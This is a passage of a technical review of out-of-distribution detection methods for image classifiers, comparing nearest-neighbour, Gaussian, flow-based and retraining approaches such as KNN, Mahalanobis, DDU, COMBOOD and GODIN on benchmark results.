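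Other researchers have kept an input-dependent temperature or a two-part score but avoided retraining the classifier. Krumpl (2024), in *ATS Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Enhancing Out of Distribution Detection Methods*, argues for post-hoc methods because retraining the classifier takes time and can make it worse on ID data.

*CORE* (2026) splits the feature vector of an already trained network into two parts. One lies along the weight vector of the predicted class and determines that class's logit. The other is perpendicular to that weight vector and has no effect on the logit. CORE scores the parts separately, using the first to measure confidence and the second to measure whether the input belongs to the training distribution. There is only one such split for a given network and input, whereas $h$ and $g$ can both be multiplied by the same factor without changing their ratio.

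## Nearest neighbours and other density estimates in feature space

The Mahalanobis score summarises each class by a mean and a shared covariance matrix, which is enough only if the features are roughly Gaussian. A detector can avoid assuming a shape by storing the training features and measuring the distance from a new input to the nearest ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed such a detector, usually called KNN, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They first applied the Henze–Zirkler test, which checks whether multivariate data could come from a Gaussian, to the features of each class, and the features failed at the 5% significance level. With many examples, however, a test can detect deviations too small to affect detection, so the failure alone doesn't show that Gaussian scoring works badly.

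### The KNN score

KNN is post-hoc and works as follows:

1. It scales the feature of every training image to length one and stores it.
2. It scales the feature of a new input in the same way and computes its Euclidean distance to the stored features.
3. It finds the $k$-th smallest of these distances, $r_k$, and returns $-r_k$ as the score.
4. It accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

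KNN doesn't use class labels. For two features $u$ and $v$ of length one, $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The nearest neighbours are therefore the training features closest in direction to the test feature.

The number $k$ is the only setting. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, $k$ is about the number of training images in one class, so the score is not very local.

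### From a distance to a density

If a small region around $z$ has volume $V$, a training feature falls into it with a probability of about $p(z)\,V$. The region that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour contains $k$ of the $n$ training features, a share of $k/n$. Setting the two equal gives the estimate that *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) uses to find inputs that a network is likely to misclassify:

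$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V(r_k)}$$

In a space with $D$ dimensions, the volume of a ball is a constant times $r_k^D$. Features of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. For features with $m$ components, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

with a constant $c$. The density falls as $r_k$ grows, so ranking inputs by $-r_k$ is the same as ranking them by estimated density.

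With two components, the sphere is a circle. Suppose seven training features lie at 0°, 5°, 10°, 12°, 90°, 95° and 100°, and $k = 2$. The second-nearest neighbour of a new feature at 8° is 3° away. The arc from 5° to 11° is 0.105 radians long, so the density is $2/(7 \times 0.105) \approx 2.7$ per radian. For a feature at 48°, the second-nearest neighbour is 38° away, so the density is only about 0.2 per radian.

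In high dimensions, small differences in distance correspond to large differences in density. For feature vectors with 512 components, increasing $r_k$ by 1% divides the estimated density by $1.01^{511}$, or about 160.

### Where the theorem places OOD data

Sun and colleagues justify the threshold on $r_k$ with a theorem about the best possible decision. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

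$$p(\text{ID} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

This requires the density of OOD features, $p_{\text{out}}$, which nobody knows in advance. The theorem assumes that $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant wherever the ID density is below some level and zero everywhere else. Under that assumption, $p(\text{ID} \mid z)$ never falls as $p_{\text{in}}(z)$ rises. A threshold on the estimated ID density, and hence on $r_k$, then gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule with the estimated densities.

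Real OOD inputs tend to come in clusters, such as pictures of one unfamiliar kind of object. Suppose half of all inputs are OOD. Feature A has an ID density of 2 and an OOD density of 10, while feature B has an ID density of 1 and an OOD density of 0.1. The probability of being ID is about 17% for A and 91% for B, but KNN ranks A as more familiar than B. The rule is then no longer optimal, although it may still work well.

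The assumption also excludes OOD features from the densest ID regions. If a network maps an unfamiliar image into the middle of a known class, KNN classifies it as ID, and so would a detector with a perfect estimate of the ID density. This is most likely to happen with near-OOD images. Sun and colleagues describe the theorem as complementary to their experiments, which can cover only a finite collection of OOD datasets.

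### What the ablations found

Sun and colleagues examined KNN's design on a ResNet-50 that they trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss. Scaling the features to length one lowered average FPR95 by 61.05 points. Since the complete method reached 38.47%, FPR95 without scaling must have been about 99.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

On this network, ID features were longer than OOD features, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, suppose two ID features of length 40 have a cosine of 0.8, which puts them 25.3 apart. An OOD feature of length 10 is only 17.3 from a training feature of length 20, even if their cosine is 0.5. After scaling all features to length 1, the distances are 0.63 and 1.0, so the ID feature is closer.

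KNN also works with a small sample of the training data. With 1% of the ImageNet training set and $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 was 39.18%, less than a percentage point above the result with all the data. This is partly because $k$ and $n$ appear in the density formula only as the ratio $k/n$. If both shrink by the same factor, the expected radius hardly changes, but the estimate becomes noisier.

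Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the $k$-th distance alone. Features from the 128-dimensional layer used for the contrastive loss worked worse than the usual 2,048-dimensional ones. Adding ReAct, which caps unusually high feature values, lowered FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45%.

### Memory and time

KNN's main drawback is that it stores the whole training set. About 1.2 million ImageNet features with 2,048 components take up roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a 1% sample takes up about 100 megabytes. The Mahalanobis score requires only 1,000 class means and one matrix, or about 25 megabytes.

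The search is fast. MSP took 7.04 milliseconds per ImageNet image, nearly all of it spent running the network. KNN took 10.47 milliseconds when searching the full training set and 7.04 when searching the 1% sample, so the smaller search added no measurable time. The Gaussian detector took 28.31 milliseconds on the same network.

### Gaussian scoring and KNN on the same network

That Gaussian detector is SSD+, which Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal introduced in 2021. It computes Mahalanobis distances to the classes of a contrastively trained network. Sun and colleagues call their own method KNN+ when they use it on such a network. Because both detectors used the same ResNet-50, its training can't explain the difference in FPR95:

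| OOD data | SSD+ | KNN+ |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 57.16% | 30.18% |
| SUN | 78.23% | 48.99% |
| Places | 81.19% | 59.15% |
| Textures | 36.37% | 15.55% |
| Mean | 63.24% | 38.47% |

On a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, the difference was much smaller than on ImageNet. Average FPR95 was 16.52% for SSD+ and 11.07% for KNN+. SSD+ did slightly better on SVHN (1.51% against 2.42%), but KNN+ did better on the harder CIFAR-100 images (38.83% against 45.50%). Sun and colleagues attribute the wider gap on ImageNet to its many classes and more complex data, which make it less accurate to model each class as a Gaussian.

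The way a detector prepares the features can matter just as much. On another contrastively trained ResNet-50, Müller and Hein lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 by 51 points just by scaling features to length one. Across their 44 ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ beat KNN by 14 points on average. The ordinary Mahalanobis score can also beat KNN without normalisation. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* reports an average FPR95 of 27.11% for Mahalanobis and 34.38% for KNN on a vision transformer. The result for SSD+ therefore doesn't show that Gaussian scoring is worse in general.

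KNN's performance depends heavily on how the network was trained. On ImageNet, its FPR95 was 54.68% with an ordinary cross-entropy network, 16 points higher than with the contrastive one. The density measure matters too. Local outlier factor, an older method that also uses distances to nearest neighbours, had an FPR95 of 40.06% on the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, compared with 11.07% for KNN+.

### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

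Density estimates that don't assume a shape for the distribution need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates this with 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube containing ten of the points needs sides of about 0.9958, so even the nearest neighbours come from almost the entire space.

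They also proved a bound on how well KNN can separate regions of high and low ID density. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the average densities of the two regions and $\hat\Delta$ the difference that KNN estimates. Then

$$\hat\Delta \ge \Delta - O\!\left(\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

For ImageNet with $k = 1{,}000$ and $m = 2{,}048$, the term $(k/n)^{1/m}$ is about 0.997. Halving it would require about $2^{2048}$ times as many training images. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for such a network.

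KNN works better than this suggests, probably because features don't fill the whole space. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that if training shrinks the spread within classes, nearly all the variance lies in the few directions between class means. A density estimate then has far fewer dimensions to cover.

This brings a different problem, because the same few high-variance directions then dominate the Euclidean distance. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments, the low-variance directions were the ones that revealed SVHN images. With unlimited data, KNN would detect a deviation along such a direction because no training features would lie nearby. With limited data, even the nearest neighbours are far away in the high-variance directions, so a small deviation in a low-variance direction adds little to the Euclidean distance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance would magnify it.

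Ghosal and colleagues' remedy, Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), changes how the network is trained. An ordinary logit multiplies each feature component by its class weight and sums the products. SNN keeps only the $s$ largest products for each class and trains with the usual cross-entropy loss on the resulting logits. The selection varies between inputs and classes, so a component that represents a screen can contribute to both "laptop" and "television". The detector then applies KNN to the trained network's features.

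On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, SNN lowered KNN's average FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25%. ID accuracy was 75.59%, compared with 75.14% for the ordinary network. The largest reported gain was on LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 66.09% to 24.43%. On CIFAR-10, the average fell from 18.50% to 14.99% on far-OOD data and from 58.34% to 50.10% on near-OOD data. The energy score, which needs no retraining, had almost the same near-OOD average, 50.64%.

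These gains don't directly confirm the theorem. At test time, SNN still measures distances between complete feature vectors, so $m$ stays the same. The improvement comes from training the network to produce different features, which may help for reasons other than dimension.

### One Gaussian per class on a regularised network

A detector can also keep the Gaussian model and make the network's features more suitable for it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, took this approach. Their method, DDU, fits a mean and a separate covariance matrix to each class and scores an input by the density of the whole mixture:

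$$q(z) = \sum_c \beta_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \hat\mu_c, \hat\Sigma_c)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density and $\beta_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. Because the covariance is not tied, the term $-\tfrac12\log|\hat\Sigma_c|$ affects the ranking, and a compact class has a higher density at its centre than a widely spread one.

The main purpose of the special training is to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues want the distance between two features to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

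$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. To encourage both, the method combines residual connections with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. A residual block computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$ below one, the distance between two inputs after the block is at least $1-L$ times their original distance.

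Practical networks don't necessarily meet this condition. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets the spectral normalisation limit to 3.0, at which the argument no longer guarantees a lower bound. *probly* (2026), which presents an uncertainty library, describes DDU's feature map as only "approximately" distance-preserving in this sense. Experiments are therefore needed to justify the regularisation.

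One of these experiments used handwritten digits, including ambiguous ones, as ID data and pictures of clothing as OOD data. The feature densities of the two groups did not overlap with a spectrally normalised ResNet-18, but they did with LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections. Softmax entropy, which is high when the class probabilities are even, could not separate clothing from ambiguous digits. DDU therefore uses the density to detect unfamiliar inputs and the softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones.

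The table compares the AUROCs of DDU, the softmax entropy of a single network and the entropy of an ensemble's averaged predictions. The ensembles contain five networks for CIFAR and three for ImageNet. ImageNet-O contains images from classes outside ImageNet-1K.

| Network | ID and OOD data | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.44% | 97.86% | 97.73% |
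| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.39% | 91.34% | 92.13% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 81.53% | 83.13% | 82.95% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 50.65% | 59.44% | 51.19% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 50.44% | 63.15% | 51.83% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 50.51% | 51.73% | 51.89% |

On CIFAR, DDU did about as well as an ensemble while running only one network, and its classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost matched the ordinary network's (95.97% against 95.98%). On ImageNet, it was the best single-network method but still not far above chance, and with VGG-16 it hardly helped.

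### Why mixtures struggle on ImageNet

Estimating a covariance matrix for every class can lead to overfitting on ImageNet, as the full model of Linderman and colleagues showed. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that a matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions is also singular. With 2,048 feature components and roughly 1,200 training images per class, the estimated variance is zero in more than 700 directions, so the density is undefined without some correction. Reducing the number of dimensions first can solve this problem.

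In two-dimensional simulations by Linderman and colleagues, completely separate matrices worked well only when every class had enough examples. But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because DDU still beat softmax entropy on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class.

The shape of the classes may be another obstacle. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, suspected that ImageNet features have too complicated a structure for a Gaussian mixture. Their method, NUQ, can use a kernel density estimate instead:

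$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n h^D} \sum_i K\!\left(\frac{z - z_i}{h}\right)$$

The kernel $K$ gives nearby training features a large weight and distant ones almost none. A kernel estimate measures how many neighbours fall within a fixed width $h$, whereas KNN measures the radius occupied by a fixed number of neighbours. NUQ's uncertainty score also depends on the neighbours' labels. It is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2(z)/\hat p(z)}$, where $\sigma^2(z)$ is large if the neighbours belong to different classes.

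On CIFAR-100, NUQ and DDU had almost the same AUROCs, such as 89.7% and 89.6% against SVHN. This is unsurprising because NUQ worked best there with a Gaussian mixture as its density estimate. On ImageNet, Kotelevskii and colleagues switched to the kernel estimate, and NUQ reached 82.4% on ImageNet-O compared with DDU's 74.1%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, NUQ reached 99.5% and DDU 80.1%. These results support their suspicion but don't prove it, since NUQ's label term may account for part of the advantage.

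Most published ImageNet networks also lack the regularisation that DDU relies on. If a network maps familiar and unfamiliar images to the same features, a more flexible density estimate can't separate them.

### Flows and diffusion models

A normalizing flow is a more flexible density model that starts from a Gaussian. It learns an invertible function $f$ that turns the features into standard Gaussian noise. The density of a feature then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

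$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(f(z);\, 0, I\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|$$

The determinant accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $z$. If $f$ is linear, fitting the flow gives the usual mean and covariance, so the Mahalanobis score is a special case.

Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, used this fact to extend the detector of Lee and colleagues. They start with the linear flow and add ten nonlinear blocks that initially change nothing. Each block leaves one half of the vector, $a$, unchanged and maps the other half, $b$, to $b\,e^{s(a)} + t(a)$, where $s$ and $t$ are small neural networks. The block is easy to invert, and the logarithm of its Jacobian determinant is the sum of the entries of $s(a)$. The flow therefore begins as a Gaussian model and departs from it only as training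 improves the fit. An ordinary nonlinear flow started at a much lower AUROC and improved erratically.

The table shows the TNR at 95% TPR for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Both methods use several layers and were tuned without OOD images, and the Mahalanobis figures include input perturbation.

| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Flow, no perturbation | Flow with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 66.5% | 57.2% | 74.1% |
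| Tiny ImageNet | 56.7% | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| LSUN | 38.4% | 61.1% | 70.4% |

With perturbation, the flow was better on all three datasets. Neither version of the flow beat the Mahalanobis detector in every test, although Zisselman and Tamar state that their method did. The unperturbed flow lost on SVHN here, and the perturbed flow lost on SVHN with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 (86.1% against 88.7%). Tuning both detectors on OOD validation images reduced the flow's advantage on LSUN from 32 points to about five (96.2% against 90.9%).

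The method trains a separate flow for every class at every layer it uses. For ImageNet, this would mean 1,000 flows per layer, each trained on about 1,200 images.

Diffusion models, which learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise, can also estimate the density of features. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains one on a network's features to test whether density-based detection fails only when applied to pixels. The paper treats KNN and the Mahalanobis score as stand-ins for a true density estimate, because both assume a larger distance means a lower density.

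### Adding a nearest-neighbour and a Gaussian score

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine the two kinds of score without retraining the network:

$$S(x) = -\sqrt{D}\,\log r_k \;+\; \log \mathcal{N}(v;\, \hat\mu, \hat\Sigma + I)$$

The first term is the KNN distance of the final feature, scaled to length one. The second is a log Gaussian density of a different vector $v$, which contains the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. COMBOOD transforms these extreme values to make their distributions more symmetric, then fits a single Gaussian to all classes together. Adding the identity matrix $I$ reduces the influence of low-variance directions.

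Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that the two parts complement each other. The final feature describes the image at the most abstract level, while the extreme values come from all layers and restore some of the magnitude information that scaling to length one removes.

COMBOOD's score is not quite a sum of two log densities, which would amount to multiplying the densities as if the two vectors were independent. The KNN density estimate would multiply $-\log r_k$ by $D-1$, which is 511 for a ResNet-18, whereas COMBOOD multiplies it by $\sqrt{512} \approx 23$. The factor $\sqrt{D}$ therefore acts as a fixed weight that greatly reduces KNN's share of the score.

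The AUROCs on OpenOOD's datasets were:

| ID dataset | OOD group | KNN | Gaussian on extreme values | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.64% | 84.77% | 91.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 92.96% | 90.50% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.18% | 70.82% | 78.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 82.40% | 79.47% | 85.86% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 80.81% | 62.77% | 81.38% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 98.01% | 88.18% | 98.44% |

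The ImageNet rows follow the first version of OpenOOD, which counted iNaturalist as near-OOD. COMBOOD improved on KNN in five of the six groups but was worse on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where the Gaussian part was weak. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, the gain came from SVHN, where AUROC rose from 84.15% to 97.69%, and from Textures. AUROC fell from 82.36% to 77.74% on MNIST and slightly on the scene photographs of Places365.

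In a test with 500 document images, KNN misclassified 79 as ID or OOD and COMBOOD misclassified 39. Rajasekaran and colleagues compared COMBOOD with KNN, ODIN, the original Mahalanobis detector and a method based on correlations between features, but not with Mahalanobis++. They also chose the multiple of the identity matrix by trying different ones on the test data, which may make the results slightly optimistic.

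## Classification accuracy and false positives compared

KNN, ODIN and the Mahalanobis scores leave a classifier's predicted labels unchanged, while GODIN's retraining can change them. Evaluating GODIN therefore requires both its FPR95 and the retrained network's ID accuracy.

### What retraining costs in accuracy

Hsu and colleagues reported the ID accuracy of ordinary networks and of all three GODIN variants, averaged over several training runs:

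| ID data | Network | Ordinary | DeConf-I | DeConf-E | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-34 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 77.0% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 80.8% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 78.5% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
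| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, heavy dropout | 78.2% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| DomainNet, 173 classes | ResNet-34 | 73.6% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 72.2% |

With ten classes, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, DeConf-C lost between 1.1 and 2.7 points, depending on the network. The largest loss was on ResNet-34, where accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.8% and classification errors rose by about one eighth.

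Hsu and colleagues think the divisor $g$ is responsible, because the network can reduce the training loss by lowering $g$ instead of raising $h$ for the right class. Some familiar images may therefore never get a high $h$. The DeConf-I result fits this explanation. DeConf-I keeps the ordinary inner product and still lost 2.5 points on ResNet-34, so the cosine isn't needed to produce the drop. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the divisor, because all three variants also exempt the weights in $h$ from weight decay.

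The heavy dropout that improved $g$ as a score on CIFAR-100 also narrowed the accuracy gap, with DeConf-C reaching 77.2%, against 78.2% for an ordinary network with the same dropout. However, it weakened detection by $\max h$ for DeConf-C and DeConf-E. For DeConf-I, dropout both narrowed the accuracy gap and improved detection by $\max h$, raising AUROC from 72.3% to 85.1%, which is still well below what the other two variants achieve without dropout.

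A developer could avoid the accuracy loss by keeping the ordinary classifier to assign labels and running a GODIN network beside it as a detector. This roughly doubles the computation, and the familiarity score and the label come from different networks.

### False positives on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues compared GODIN with the post-hoc scores in 2022. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, computed the post-hoc scores from it, and trained a second network with the DeConf-C loss. (Their contrastively trained networks, which suit KNN better, are not part of this comparison.) The table shows FPR95:

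| OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | GODIN | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 59.66% | 53.78% | 9.24% | 18.72% | 27.97% |
| LSUN, cropped | 45.21% | 10.93% | 67.73% | 11.52% | 18.50% |
| iSUN | 54.57% | 28.44% | 6.02% | 30.02% | 24.68% |
| Textures | 66.45% | 55.59% | 23.21% | 33.58% | 26.74% |
| Places365 | 62.46% | 43.40% | 83.50% | 55.25% | 47.84% |
| Mean | 57.67% | 38.43% | 37.94% | 29.82% | 29.15% |
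| ID accuracy | 94.21% | 94.21% | 94.21% | 93.64% | 94.21% |

KNN and GODIN have almost the same mean FPR95, and the Mahalanobis score's is about eight points higher. But its FPR95 varies widely between datasets, from 6.02% to 83.50%. It was the best of the five methods on SVHN, iSUN and Textures and the worst on LSUN and Places365. Its median FPR95, 23.21%, is lower than KNN's 26.74% and GODIN's 30.02%. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all consist largely of scene photographs, so the subject of the pictures can't explain why the Mahalanobis score did well on iSUN and badly on the other two.

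KNN had the best mean result across the five datasets, though it was not the best on any single one. It was never worse than 48%, which is an advantage for a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

The gap between GODIN and the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 is small, and which method does better depends on the experiment. In a second comparison, using a DenseNet and five OOD datasets, Sun and colleagues measured a mean FPR95 of 28.98% for GODIN and 35.88% for the Mahalanobis score. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) also used a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but with six OOD datasets, and found the opposite order, with 34.25% for GODIN and 31.42% for the Mahalanobis score.

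### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The Mahalanobis score fell far behind the other methods when the ID dataset had more classes. Sun and colleagues also trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100, where mean FPR95 was 82.02% for the Mahalanobis score, 71.25% for GODIN, 65.10% for ODIN and 50.39% for KNN. On SVHN, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score rose from 9.24% with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset to 87.09% with CIFAR-100.

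GODIN performed unevenly in this test. Its FPR95 was 11.70% on LSUN but 94.25% on iSUN, where it did about as well as random guessing. Hsu and colleagues had measured 24.7% on iSUN with the same ID dataset and architecture. GODIN lost no accuracy, reaching 74.92% compared with 74.89% for the ordinary network. However, Hsu and colleagues' ordinary network was much more accurate, at 78.5%, so the loss may appear only when the ordinary network is well trained.

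On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and four OOD datasets:

| OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | GODIN | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.99% | 47.66% | 97.00% | 61.91% | 59.77% |
| SUN | 70.83% | 60.15% | 98.50% | 60.83% | 68.88% |
| Places | 73.99% | 67.89% | 98.40% | 63.70% | 78.15% |
| Textures | 68.00% | 50.23% | 55.80% | 77.85% | 10.90% |
| Mean | 66.95% | 56.48% | 87.43% | 66.07% | 54.68% |
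| ID accuracy | 75.08% | 75.08% | 75.08% | 70.43% | 75.08% |

The Mahalanobis score was worse than guessing on three of the four datasets. On SUN and Places its AUROC was about 42%, so more often than not it rated an unfamiliar image as more familiar than an ImageNet image. Mahalanobis++ later fixed much of this weakness on many networks.

GODIN retrains the classifier, but on ImageNet its mean FPR95 was less than one point lower than MSP's, and its classification accuracy was 4.65 points lower. ODIN, which does not retrain the classifier, had a mean FPR95 almost ten points lower than GODIN's.

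KNN's first place rests on Textures. Without that dataset, its mean rises to 68.9%, worse than MSP's 66.6%, GODIN's 62.1% and ODIN's 58.6%. KNN seems to recognise close-up patterns such as fabric or bark very well on this network, while scenes and plants escape it about as often as they escape MSP. (The printed mean of 54.68% is also slightly too high, as the four values average 54.43%.)

On a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, KNN beat the Mahalanobis score on all four datasets, with an average FPR95 of 38.0% against 63.2%. Sun and colleagues did not test GODIN on this model.

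*DICE* contains the same ImageNet figures for MSP, ODIN, GODIN and the Mahalanobis score, to the second decimal. The two papers share an author and evidently a set of measurements, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures.

### Running time and the perturbation step

Sun and colleagues timed each method on ImageNet. GODIN took 7.04 milliseconds per image, the same as MSP. Input perturbation should have made GODIN clearly slower, but they do not say whether they used it, and it can't be inferred from the timings. ODIN, which normally perturbs its input too, took 7.05 milliseconds, so either both methods ran without perturbation or the measurement left it out.

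Omitting perturbation would probably not change GODIN's ranking much, since perturbation added little to DeConf-C in Hsu and colleagues' tests. The omission could affect ODIN more.

The Mahalanobis score took 35.83 milliseconds, five times as long as MSP. *DICE* attributes the delay to inverting the covariance matrix, but a detector needs to do this only once, before scoring any images. Expanding the squared distance into its three terms reduces each score to about 6 million multiplications for 2,048 feature components and 1,000 classes, whereas a ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion to process the image. The extra 29 milliseconds must come from the implementation or from additional passes through the network.

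Reported times for KNN also disagree. Sun and colleagues measured 10.31 milliseconds to search the full training set. Zhang and colleagues, who timed batches of 200 images on the same architecture, list KNN among the methods that can slow a detector by orders of magnitude. Searching only a 1% sample of the training features would reduce the slowdown.

### The same methods on OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 applies one protocol to all of these methods. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set each post-hoc method's parameters with separate ID and OOD validation images, whose OOD classes do not overlap with those in the test. They trained three networks per method on the three smaller ID datasets and used a single ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The table shows AUROC, so higher is better here:

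| ID dataset | OOD group | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Relative | KNN | GODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 82.87% | 84.20% | 89.80% | 90.64% | 89.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 87.96% | 89.72% | 92.20% | 92.96% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 79.90% | 58.69% | 80.15% | 80.18% | 77.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 79.28% | 69.39% | 82.92% | 82.40% | 85.67% |
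| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 80.27% | 61.93% | 82.57% | 81.57% | 77.28% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 91.71% | 74.72% | 88.06% | 93.16% | 92.33% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02% | 74.75% | 55.44% | 76.99% | 71.10% | 70.77% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23% | 89.47% | 74.25% | 86.38% | 90.18% | 85.51% |

ID accuracy fell with GODIN on every dataset:

| ID dataset | Ordinary network | GODIN | Loss |
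|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 94.70% | 0.36 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 74.46% | 2.79 points |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.37% | 84.56% | 1.81 points |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.18% | 74.85% | 1.33 points |

In far-OOD detection on the two CIFAR datasets, GODIN beat the scores in the table and all 20 post-hoc methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100, it led the relative Mahalanobis score by 2.75 points, but the size of that lead is uncertain because GODIN's results had a standard deviation of 1.58 points between training runs.

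GODIN is weak at near-OOD detection. It improved on MSP by one point on CIFAR-10 but was three to six points worse on the other three datasets. Hsu and colleagues had already found this weakness on DomainNet. When the OOD images were photographs of new classes, DeConf-C had an AUROC of 69.8%, compared with MSP's 75.1%, and it accepted 86.0% of them as in-distribution. It did much better on sketches of known classes, with an AUROC of 84.5% against MSP's 75.5%. GODIN thus detected changes of style better than new kinds of object. Its classification accuracy on photographs of known classes was 1.4 points lower than the ordinary network's.

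GODIN lost much less accuracy on ImageNet-1K than the 4.65 points in Sun and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained network for 30 epochs when a training method had no official ImageNet network. Fine-tuning keeps the network close to the original classifier, but it may also limit how much GODIN reshapes the features.

The plain Mahalanobis score came last in six of the eight rows. The relative score beat it by more than 20 points in near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. The relative score roughly matched MSP on near-OOD data and had the highest value in the table on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues also ran a multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues' detector. It did worse than the single-layer version in all eight rows, and its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 46.31%, which is below chance.

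KNN had the highest AUROC in three rows of the table, more than any other method. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, however, it scored five points lower than MSP.

RotPred is one alternative to GODIN for developers who are willing to retrain. It trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as its class. RotPred beat GODIN in seven of the eight rows and had higher ID accuracy on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, its far-OOD AUROC was 88.40% and its accuracy was 76.03%. However, Zhang and colleagues count it among the slow methods.

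These figures come from OpenOOD version 1.5. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), launched with that release in June 2023 and still accompanies it. The GODIN results in both comparisons are therefore several years old, and both comparisons predate Mahalanobis++.

### From percentages to errors

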